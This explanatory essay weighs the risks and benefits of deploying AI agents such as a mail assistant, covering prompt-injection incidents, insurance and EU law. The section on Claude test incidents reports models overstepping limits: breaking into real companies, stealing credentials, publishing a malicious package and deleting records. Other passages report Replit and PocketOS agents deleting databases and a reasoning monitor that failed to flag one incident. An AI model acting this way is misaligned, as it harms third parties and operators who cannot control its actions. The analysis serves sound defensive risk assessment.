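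Somebody hijacked Amazon Q, a programming assistant, by submitting a malicious change to its code that instructed the agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. The same article reports no resulting loss, and it wrongly groups this incident with the Replit one as patterns that need no attacker.

Two other companies are confirmed victims of tests of Claude models. A model copied one company's user data and deleted part of it, and a model used stolen credentials to enter the live database of the other, a security company.

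| Case | Main cause | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp and ForcedLeak attacks | Outsider's instructions | No named victim |
| Amazon Q, hijacked extension | Outsider's instructions | No loss reported |
| Replit, 2025 | Model's own conduct, with too much access | Deleted database with more than 1,200 executive records |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Model's own conduct, with weak containment | Break-in to a real company's systems |
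| Claude tests, disclosed July to September 2026 | Model's own conduct, with a configuration error | Stolen data and credentials, deleted records |
| Attacks with Artex and similar tools, autumn 2026 | Misuse by the person running the model | Intrusions and disruption |

The compromised LiteLLM package fits none of these causes, because it began with an ordinary theft of publishing credentials.

### How Claude models entered real systems

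After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The company found a fourth in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In September, Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents in a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

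All four cases happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but was given no limits on which systems it could attack. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, the machines had a working internet connection that neither company knew about. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards against hacking in its released products, to measure what the models could do without them.

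Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. It made the same mistake in four runs. Across them, it took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the most aggressive run, it also downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account.

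Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the users were real, but it treated the company as part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed the decision with small changes to test what would have stopped the model. In unmodified replays, the model accessed the real site 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

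Claude Mythos 5 read that someone at its fictional target would install a Python package that did not yet exist on the public registry PyPI, so it published a malicious package under that name. Registering required an email address, and email providers required a phone number. The model looked for money and cryptocurrency to buy a number before it found a free email service that PyPI accepted. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One system leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the live database of the company that owned it.

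Before the upload, Mythos 5 wrote that the registry "smells like the REAL internet". One step later it wrote that a real upload would be wrong, and then concluded that it must be in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, compared with about 1% that the model had recognised during the original run.

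During an exercise, an unreleased research model lost its target when the target machine shut down after 24 hours. After some tests, the model wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica of the internet. It then scanned roughly 9,000 other systems and broke into a real company's application, partly by SQL injection. It eventually recognised that the company was real and stopped. Anthropic had found the model's decision to stop encouraging in July, but when it replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

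In the fourth case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit the exercise eight times, but a second configuration error had disabled the command for doing so. Between those attempts, it got into a third party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's private information.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the model's disposition to behave as its developers intend). By September, it had concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions and no goal beyond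 finishing the exercise.

McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that long-established security basics decide the outcome in such cases. McKerchar writes for Sophos, which sells security products, but Anthropic also believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But isolation can't be the whole answer, because many useful agents need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers deliberately connected it to the internet.

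Newer models do better but are still unreliable. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic estimates that auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of the first three incidents. Another of its monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation. These results come from Anthropic, whose own models did the damage, and it has given the independent evaluator METR wide access for a separate investigation.

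People don't normally ask a mail assistant to hack a company, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But the Replit assistant was doing ordinary programming when it ignored an instruction to change nothing.

### Attackers who use AI

Other harm comes from people who deliberately use AI to attack others. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, covers a November 24 post in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use agent software such as Artex, which companies normally use to test their own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Artex was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that some of the incidents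 known to the NCSC disrupted organisations' operations.

The agents use old methods. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists default or leaked passwords, configuration mistakes and weak points in the interfaces programs use to exchange data. The agents find these weaknesses in minutes and keep trying. According to CyberScoop, the NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

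That assessment supports Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience, since the defences already exist and work against attackers who use AI. But the attacks succeeded against organisations that had not adopted those defences. Even a company that has never installed an LLM can be a victim, so switching off a mail assistant would not protect against these attacks.

### What a short list of losses can show

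People who consider the risk manageable can point out that researchers have published working injections since 2023, and that none of the injection cases above has a known cost. Conventional attacks do far more visible damage. One in 2025 cost the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover more than $260 million in direct losses, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. If deceiving agents were easy and profitable, criminals would probably have used it more by now.

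A less comforting explanation, from Google, is that attackers weigh effort against reward. Injections used to be difficult, and even a hijacked system often failed to carry out the harmful action. Google expects more and better attacks as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. The NCSC's findings also suggest that criminals have little need to write messages that deceive agents while default passwords still work. If companies fix the easily exploited weaknesses and give their agents more access, injections will become more attractive.

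The number of recorded losses therefore depends on much more than how easily a model gives way. Suppose N agents each read an average of a hostile messages a year, a share s of those messages succeed, and someone notices and reports a share d of the successes. The expected number of recorded losses is

N × a × s × d.

In an invented example, a million agents each read one hostile message a year. If 0.2% of the messages succeed and 5% of the successes are discovered, attackers succeed 2,000 times but only 100 cases are recorded. A model ten times easier to fool would produce the same 100 cases if attackers sent a tenth as many messages. If they then sent a million, its losses would grow tenfold.

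Reporting gaps lower d. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 but warned 8,500 organisations that attackers might have compromised them. Some of those warnings may have been false alarms, so the figures don't give a value for d, but they suggest that many victims don't notice attacks or don't report them. After the Claude incidents, the two organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed anything.

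Some kinds of harm are more likely to be reported than others. People notice when their files vanish or money leaves their account, so the scarcity of such reports is reasonable evidence that agents have not yet caused this damage on a large scale. The scarcity of reports about leaks is much weaker evidence that leaks are rare, because copying a contract leaves the original in place and its owner may not notice. Reports can also overstate harm, because security companies gain attention by presenting a demonstration as an incident.

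As use grows, the number of incidents can rise even while each agent becomes safer. A large number of incidents in 2027 would therefore not by itself show that LLMs are unsafe by default. Likewise, the small number of incidents before agents had access to much of value is little evidence that they are safe.

The losses recorded so far may also be a poor guide to future harm, because attackers' tools have changed so quickly and most of those losses predate the AI models discussed here. The AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong controls and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The models ran without their usual safeguards, and the NCSC warned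 against concluding that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation. Even so, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* argues that such progress changes the calculation for every organisation.

### Normalization of deviance

Critics of the optimistic reading compare it to the reasoning that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights. The design did not allow for any such damage, but managers and engineers came to accept it as the shuttles kept returning safely. A seal failed on an unusually cold morning in January 1986, and Challenger broke apart with seven people aboard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch, called the gradual acceptance of such damage the "normalization of deviance".

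The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Diane Vaughan's idea to LLMs in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). He argues that companies know a model's output is unreliable and that outsiders can manipulate it, but they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security, and each time nothing goes wrong they feel safer removing a check.

The space shuttle had flown safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster. At the usual 95% confidence level, 24 safe flights can't rule out a risk of about 12% per flight, so the record was never strong evidence of safety. Agents have completed far more sessions, and their record is stronger evidence in that respect. But every earlier shuttle had launched in warmer weather, so the engineers had little evidence about launching in the cold. Similarly, a million agent sessions without an attacker provide little evidence about a session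 with one.

There is some evidence that people lower their guard when using agents. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more requests. The Claude incidents also partly fit Vaughan's pattern. Anthropic had already described milder recklessness in its system cards, such as Claude Mythos Preview using low-level access to search for users' credentials, but its testing before release found no sign of behaviour this severe. The open internet connection was a different kind of failure, because people can't get used to a fault they don't know about.

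Rehberger warns against bad reasoning, but his argument doesn't show that a disaster is coming. People have also relaxed about many technologies that were safe. Whether a company is right to relax depends on its reasons. It has good reason to widen its mail assistant's access if it has first tested the assistant against current attacks and limited what a successful one could take. Six months without a complaint is weak evidence, since a theft might have produced no complaint.

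Decoys can help a company judge whether months without a noticed incident were really free of them. The NCSC's advice on AI-driven attacks includes planting honeytokens, decoys that no legitimate user would touch. A fake contract in the assistant's folder, containing a password that raises an alarm when anyone tries it, could expose a leak that would otherwise go unnoticed. The alarm would come after the theft, however, and the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned after the summer's incidents that detection alone will not be enough.

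## How to weigh benefits against the remaining risk

Some risk will remain even after a company tests its mail assistant, contains it and plants decoys. Whether that risk is worth taking depends partly on how useful the assistant is, which attack tests don't measure.

The basic rule for such decisions has two parts. A company should deploy a system if the benefit exceeds the cost of safeguards plus the expected loss, and it should keep adding safeguards as long as each one prevents more expected loss than it costs. For attacks on the mail assistant, the first part can be written as

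B > C + n × p × V,

where B is the yearly benefit, C is the yearly cost of safeguards, n is the number of hostile messages the assistant reads in a year, p is the share of them that succeed, and V is the average loss from each success.

Any useful work that a safeguard stops the assistant from doing should count against that safeguard. A safeguard's value also depends on the others already in place. A filter that catches half of all hostile messages prevents a large loss if the assistant can mail out contracts, but only a small one if another safeguard already stops it from doing so. The assistant's benefit should be measured against the best alternative, which may be a simpler tool rather than doing everything by hand.

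### How much time people save

Many of the most impressive figures on benefits come from surveys. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million exchanges with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research.

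That figure is the scientists' own estimate, and most of the paper's authors work for Google. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that the scientists came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Among scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, so some of the time saved at one stage of research only adds to the work waiting at the next.

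Office workers report a similar pattern. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 people who said AI saved them about 11 hours a week. They also spent more than six hours a week checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning requests. An AI company sponsors the institute that ran the survey.

Experiments give a firmer basis, because they compare people who have the tool with similar people who don't. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the mail assistant. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to a random half of 7,137 workers. Copilot can summarise email threads, flag messages that need an answer and draft replies. Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent on email, so the result didn't depend on their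 memory.

Before the experiment, the workers averaged 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by an average of 1.3 hours across everyone who received it, including people who hardly used it. For workers who used it in more than half of the weeks, the estimated reduction was 3.6 hours, or 31%. Time in meetings didn't change significantly. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft. The tools are now old, so a current assistant might save more. Usage also varied widely, from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, which matters for a company planning its own deployment.

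AI can also let people do work they could not do before. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) studied 673 final-year IT apprentices at German vocational schools, giving a random subset access to AI. On tasks beyond their formal training, access raised the apprentices' productivity by 26 to 31 percentage points without reducing their immediate understanding of the tasks.

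However, AI can speed up work while lowering its quality. In a randomised experiment with 128 workers at an industrial company, reported in *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026), AI made people faster on all three tasks tested. Quality rose when they had to package existing knowledge or create something new, but fell when they had to acquire knowledge. This suggests that an assistant that drafts replies may be worth more than one that employees rely on to find out what a contract says.

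Experiments that compare work with and without AI are getting harder to run because people don't want to give up the tools. METR (2026) reports that in its first trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both results are statistically compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

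An employer who multiplies hours saved by wages will overestimate its own benefit from AI. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) estimated from a representative survey of Korean workers that AI reduced working time by 3.8%, but the time people saved had almost no correlation with changes in their output. Workers benefited by taking most of the gain as leisure on the job.

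Average time savings also hide large differences between workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults and found that 9% of workers accounted for more than half of the hours saved. A company could therefore keep much of the benefit, and expose fewer mailboxes, by giving the assistant only to heavy users.

### Finding and repairing flaws

LLMs improve security when they find flaws that people then fix. Google credited AI with helping to find and fix 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 updates combined (Shah, 2026, *Google says AI fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome*). One critical flaw had been in the code for over 13 years. These fixes benefit everyone who uses Chrome, including people who never use an LLM.

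Finding flaws is worth much less if nobody fixes them. Participants in Project Glasswing reported thousands of flaws, but seven months after the project began, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 resulting repairs (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Google controls both the search for flaws in Chrome and the updates that fix them, which probably explains part of the contrast with Glasswing.

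People still do much of the checking, so the cost of their time should be weighed against the benefits too. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, built a chain of AI agents that found more than 100 serious flaws in two days during an investigation into stolen source code. According to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026), Mandiant's consultants reproduce each attack before they accept a finding.

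The ability to find security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent the 81 flaws to Firefox's maker with suggested fixes, and that the model also wrote 948 working exploits for the Linux kernel.

None of this justifies connecting an LLM to a mailbox, because a company has to judge each deployment by the benefits and risks it adds. A tool that searches the company's own code doesn't need to read clients' contracts or email strangers, so the company can get most of the benefit without the mail assistant's risk.

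### The mail assistant in figures

Suppose a company gives the assistant to 200 employees. It saves each of them two hours a week for 48 weeks, and the company values an hour at $40, so the benefit is $768,000 a year after subscription fees. The assistant reads 500 hostile messages a year, and each successful one costs the company $250,000. These figures are invented, though the two-hour saving falls between the two estimates from the Copilot experiment. The example leaves out the assistant's own mistakes.

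If 0.2% of the messages succeed (the rate for single attempts on Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's fixed test), the company should expect one compromise a year and a loss of $250,000. The benefit would exceed that loss by $518,000. If 5% succeed, the company should expect 25 compromises a year and a loss of $6.25 million, about eight times the benefit.

Now suppose the company stops the assistant from sending anything to outsiders. Employees have to send those replies themselves, so the benefit falls by 20% to $614,400. A successful attack can still distort a summary or misfile some mail, but it can no longer steal a contract, so the average loss falls to $10,000.

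| | Yearly benefit | Net gain if 0.2% succeed | Net gain if 5% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can send mail outside | $768,000 | $518,000 | −$5,482,000 |
| Can't send mail outside | $614,400 | $604,400 | $364,400 |

The restriction costs $153,600 in lost benefit. It prevents $240,000 of expected loss at the lower success rate and $6 million at the higher one, so it pays for itself in both cases. It also makes the company's result depend much less on the success rate, which nobody knows well. The share of hostile messages that can succeed before the assistant loses money rises from about 0.6% to about 12%.

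At a low enough success rate, the restriction isn't worth having. If only 0.1% of messages succeed, the company gains $643,000 without it and $609,400 with it. But a manager would have to be very sure of that rate before dropping the restriction. Suppose she is 95% confident that the rate is 0.1% and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is really 5%, perhaps because someone has invented a new kind of attack. The average rate, weighted by those probabilities, is 0.345%. At that rate the expected gain is $336,750 without the restriction and $597,150 with it, so the restriction is the better choice even though she thinks it is probably unnecessary.

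Containment matters most when the success rate, p, is uncertain. It lowers V, which depends on what the assistant can reach. Making the model more resistant lowers p, but the company then has to rely on its estimate of p while attackers try to raise it.

The estimate of V can be wrong too. If one attack in ten gets around the restriction, for example by hiding the contract's text in the address of an image, the average loss rises from $10,000 to $34,000. At a 5% success rate, the company would then lose $235,600 a year. But engineers can list an assistant's outgoing channels and test each one, which is easier than anticipating every message that might deceive a model.

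The calculation also counts every compromise as a new loss. In practice, the second theft of the same contract costs less than the first, and a company that suffered several thefts would switch the assistant off long before the twenty-fifth. The $6.25 million is therefore best read as a reason to stop early, which a company can do only if it notices the thefts.

### Rare but enormous losses

An expected loss is an average, which is a poor guide for some risks. Suppose a law firm has $5 million in assets, and its AI assistant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of leaking files, which would cost the firm $500 million. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so under the basic rule the firm would readily accept the risk in return for savings of $768,000.

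But the firm would not survive that leak, so it could not make up the loss with later years' savings. It can pay only $5 million, and its clients would bear nearly all the rest. Because bankruptcy limits what the owners can lose, their expected loss is about $500 a year, and the rule gives the firm almost no reason to prevent its worst possible accident.

The probability is also nearly impossible to check. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 10,000 per year at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 30,000 independent years of use without such a leak. Tests with a few hundred scenarios are far too small, and the models change every few months. If the true chance were 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $5 million a year.

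Kapoor and Narayanan make the same objection to forecasts of AI catastrophe, and it applies equally to reassuring estimates. A firm that can't estimate the chance of ruin can still limit its losses. It could deny the assistant access to its most sensitive cases, so that no single compromise can bankrupt it, or follow David C's advice and do without the assistant.

### One model, thousands of customers

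The rule also treats each company separately, although many companies depend on the same few models. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to a compromised assistant. The expected total loss is $100 million a year.

If the compromises are unrelated, about 100 companies suffer one each year, and in 95 years out of 100 the number is between roughly 80 and 120. Insurers, security firms and courts can plan for that. If all the companies use one model and a single attack works on every copy, no company is compromised in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year all of them are, losing $10 billion in total. Each company's risk is 1% a year in both cases, so no company could tell from its own figures which case it is in.

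Using a variety of models would help, but only to a limited extent. In the Gray Swan contest, one attack template with minor rewording worked on nine models. A company also has little reason to pay for variety, because others get most of the benefit. Running two models might even increase the company's own exposure, if an attacker needs to fool only one of them.

The same problem occurs on a smaller scale within one company. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* points out that an employee's bad email reaches one customer, whereas an AI system may repeat a mistake with every customer before anyone notices.

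### People who never agreed to the risk

The $250,000 in the worked example covers only the company's own loss. A client whose contract leaks may lose more, and had no say in the decision to use the assistant. If each compromise also cost clients $600,000 that the company didn't have to repay, the company would still gain $518,000 a year at the 0.2% success rate, but the company and its clients together would lose $82,000 a year.

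Legal liability can correct this by making the company pay for the harm it causes, and Kapoor and Narayanan now support it for AI companies whose agents do damage. But many leaks go unnoticed or can't be traced, and some companies couldn't pay, so victims would still bear many of the losses.

A deployment with a positive total can still be unfair. Suppose clients lost $400,000 per compromise instead. Everyone together would gain $118,000 a year, but only because the company gained more than its clients lost. Unless the company lowered their fees or compensated them, clients would bear losses for its convenience. A law firm could at least tell its clients that an LLM reads their mail and let them refuse.

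Outsiders can also gain, and a fair account has to include both effects. Millions of people benefit from fixes to Chrome without paying for them, and they would be worse off if a company stopped such work because it considered only its own return.

### Expected value, ALARP and precaution

Long before LLMs, regulators developed principles for dealing with rare accidents and harm to people who hadn't agreed to the risk. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects the EU's treatment of residual risk to some of these principles, including precaution, proportionality and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

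ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a principle from British safety law, requires an employer to take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An expected-value test justifies a safeguard only if it prevents at least as much loss as it costs. British practice also treats some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefit, except in extraordinary circumstances.

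In the worked example, when 0.1% of hostile messages succeed, barring outside mail costs $153,600 and prevents $120,000 of expected loss. The company should allow outside mail under expected value but probably bar it under ALARP, because a cost of 1.28 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. If the rate were 0.01%, the same restriction would prevent only $12,000 of expected loss, and the company could reasonably refuse it.

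The extra weight on safety makes sense when whoever pays for a safeguard isn't the person it protects, or when the estimate of risk may be too low. Both conditions apply when a mail assistant handles clients' files. But "grossly disproportionate" has no fixed threshold, so engineers could reasonably disagree about whether a company has done enough. ALARP also developed in response to deaths and injuries at work, where spending more than the expected loss is easier to justify than it is for protecting a florist's delivery addresses.

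The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. *Risk Reasonableness* describes the principle as "preventing serious or irreparable harm under uncertainty". Under the moderate hazard view, which applies this principle, a law firm should restrict the assistant until the firm could tolerate the worst leak.

Precaution gives contradictory advice when applied to everything, because doing without a technology can also cause serious harm. For example, criminals may break into a hospital's systems through a flaw that an LLM could have found. Precaution is most useful when the possible harm is irreversible and waiting does little damage. Leaking a secret is irreversible, but the damage from waiting depends on the job. A firm that keeps outside mail from its assistant for six months loses some convenience, and meanwhile it can learn how the assistant behaves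 on harmless mail.

Expected value is a good guide when losses are frequent and moderate and fall on the company that benefits. Reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is better for harm to clients and other outsiders, and precaution is better for losses that would ruin the company or be irreversible. A single assistant may need all three, since the mailbox it reads can contain both lunch invitations and a client's trade secrets.

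### The EU's test of acceptable risk

For AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*). The maker must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then control those it can't eliminate, and then give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. The ISO/IEC guide has nearly the same order.

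The mail assistant would not normally count as high-risk, but a system that scores job applicants' CVs, as in David C's example, would. Suppose its maker finds that hidden text in a CV can raise the applicant's score. Under the basic rule, a large enough saving in recruiters' time could outweigh the harm to better candidates. Article 9(5) doesn't mention the benefit to the employer, and each hazard has to pass separately, so the maker can't offset this one by making the system unusually safe in other respects.

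The Act doesn't define "acceptable" with a number, and the sentence doesn't specify who judges it. The maker, who profits from the sale, will judge it first. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* argued that the test in the European Commission's original proposal was unworkable. It supported European Parliament amendments that would introduce reasonableness and cost-benefit comparisons, along with guidance from regulators and a greater role for the people affected.

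The final text moved part of the way. As reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 9 covers only risks that the maker can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, and it refers to an "appropriate balance" in carrying out the requirements. But it keeps the phrase "technically feasible", which is stricter than "reasonably practicable". Taking a tool away from an agent is always technically feasible, so a literal reading could require makers to remove useful features for tiny gains in safety. Courts and regulators will therefore probably read the phrase together with the words about reasonableness and balance.

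The article covers risks that makers can reasonably mitigate, and containment mitigates prompt injection even if the model's weakness to it is permanent. A maker's argument that prompt injection falls outside the article because nobody can eliminate it therefore looks weak.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for those built into products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, a company that buys a CV-scoring system can't assume anyone has applied the test, though it can ask the maker for the same analysis in the contract.

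### What insurers will cover

Insurers lose money if they underprice expected losses, so their decisions in 2026 are useful evidence about which AI risks they think they can estimate.

In January, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for much of the US market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Under the broadest form, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, a company's general liability policy no longer covers bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions immediately.

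Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now state explicitly that a security failure caused by AI is still a security failure. But they often cap the payment, so a company with $5 million of cover might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim. In the worked example, $500,000 would pay for two compromises.

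Most insurance policies don't mention AI. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall under policies that neither include nor exclude them, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) advises business customers that traditional policies still cover many AI losses, but that this may change at renewal.

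The exclusions are weak evidence that agents are easy to hijack. Many of the claims that worry insurers involve defamation, copyright or bad advice. A solar company, for example, is suing Google for more than $110 million because an AI summary invented a legal case against the company. Insurers may also exclude a risk because they have too few past claims to price it, and some of those risks will turn out to be small.

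Their worry about shared models is more informative. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but described a failure in a widely used model as "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Some policies now exclude events in which one AI failure hits many customers at once. As in the example of the 10,000 companies, insurers can cover a hundred separate losses a year from premiums, but 10,000 in one year could bankrupt an insurer.

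The largest AI developers face a shortage of cover too. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million. The head of Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance, said that the billions of dollars of cover the biggest developers want don't exist anywhere. Marsh, a broker that represents insurance buyers, has called the exclusions a "backward step". He and Marsh both have an interest in drawing attention to the gap.

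Agents also make it less clear which incidents cyber insurance covers. In April 2026, a programming agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the production databases and their backups in nine seconds, using valid credentials that gave it too many permissions. Infosecurity Magazine points out that insurers usually write cyber policies with an intruder in mind, and here there was none. Prompt injection falls between these cases because an outsider is involved but never breaks in. A company should ask its insurer whether prompt injection is covered before relying on the policy.

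Insurance could improve safety as well as pay for failures. Insurers often test AI systems in simulations before they offer cover, and they can make safeguards a condition of the policy. An insurer that charged less for an assistant that cannot exchange email with outsiders would give customers a reason to restrict the assistant even when they underestimate the risk. The insurer would have much less reason to care about losses that its policies exclude, or about clients who never find out that someone has copied their files.
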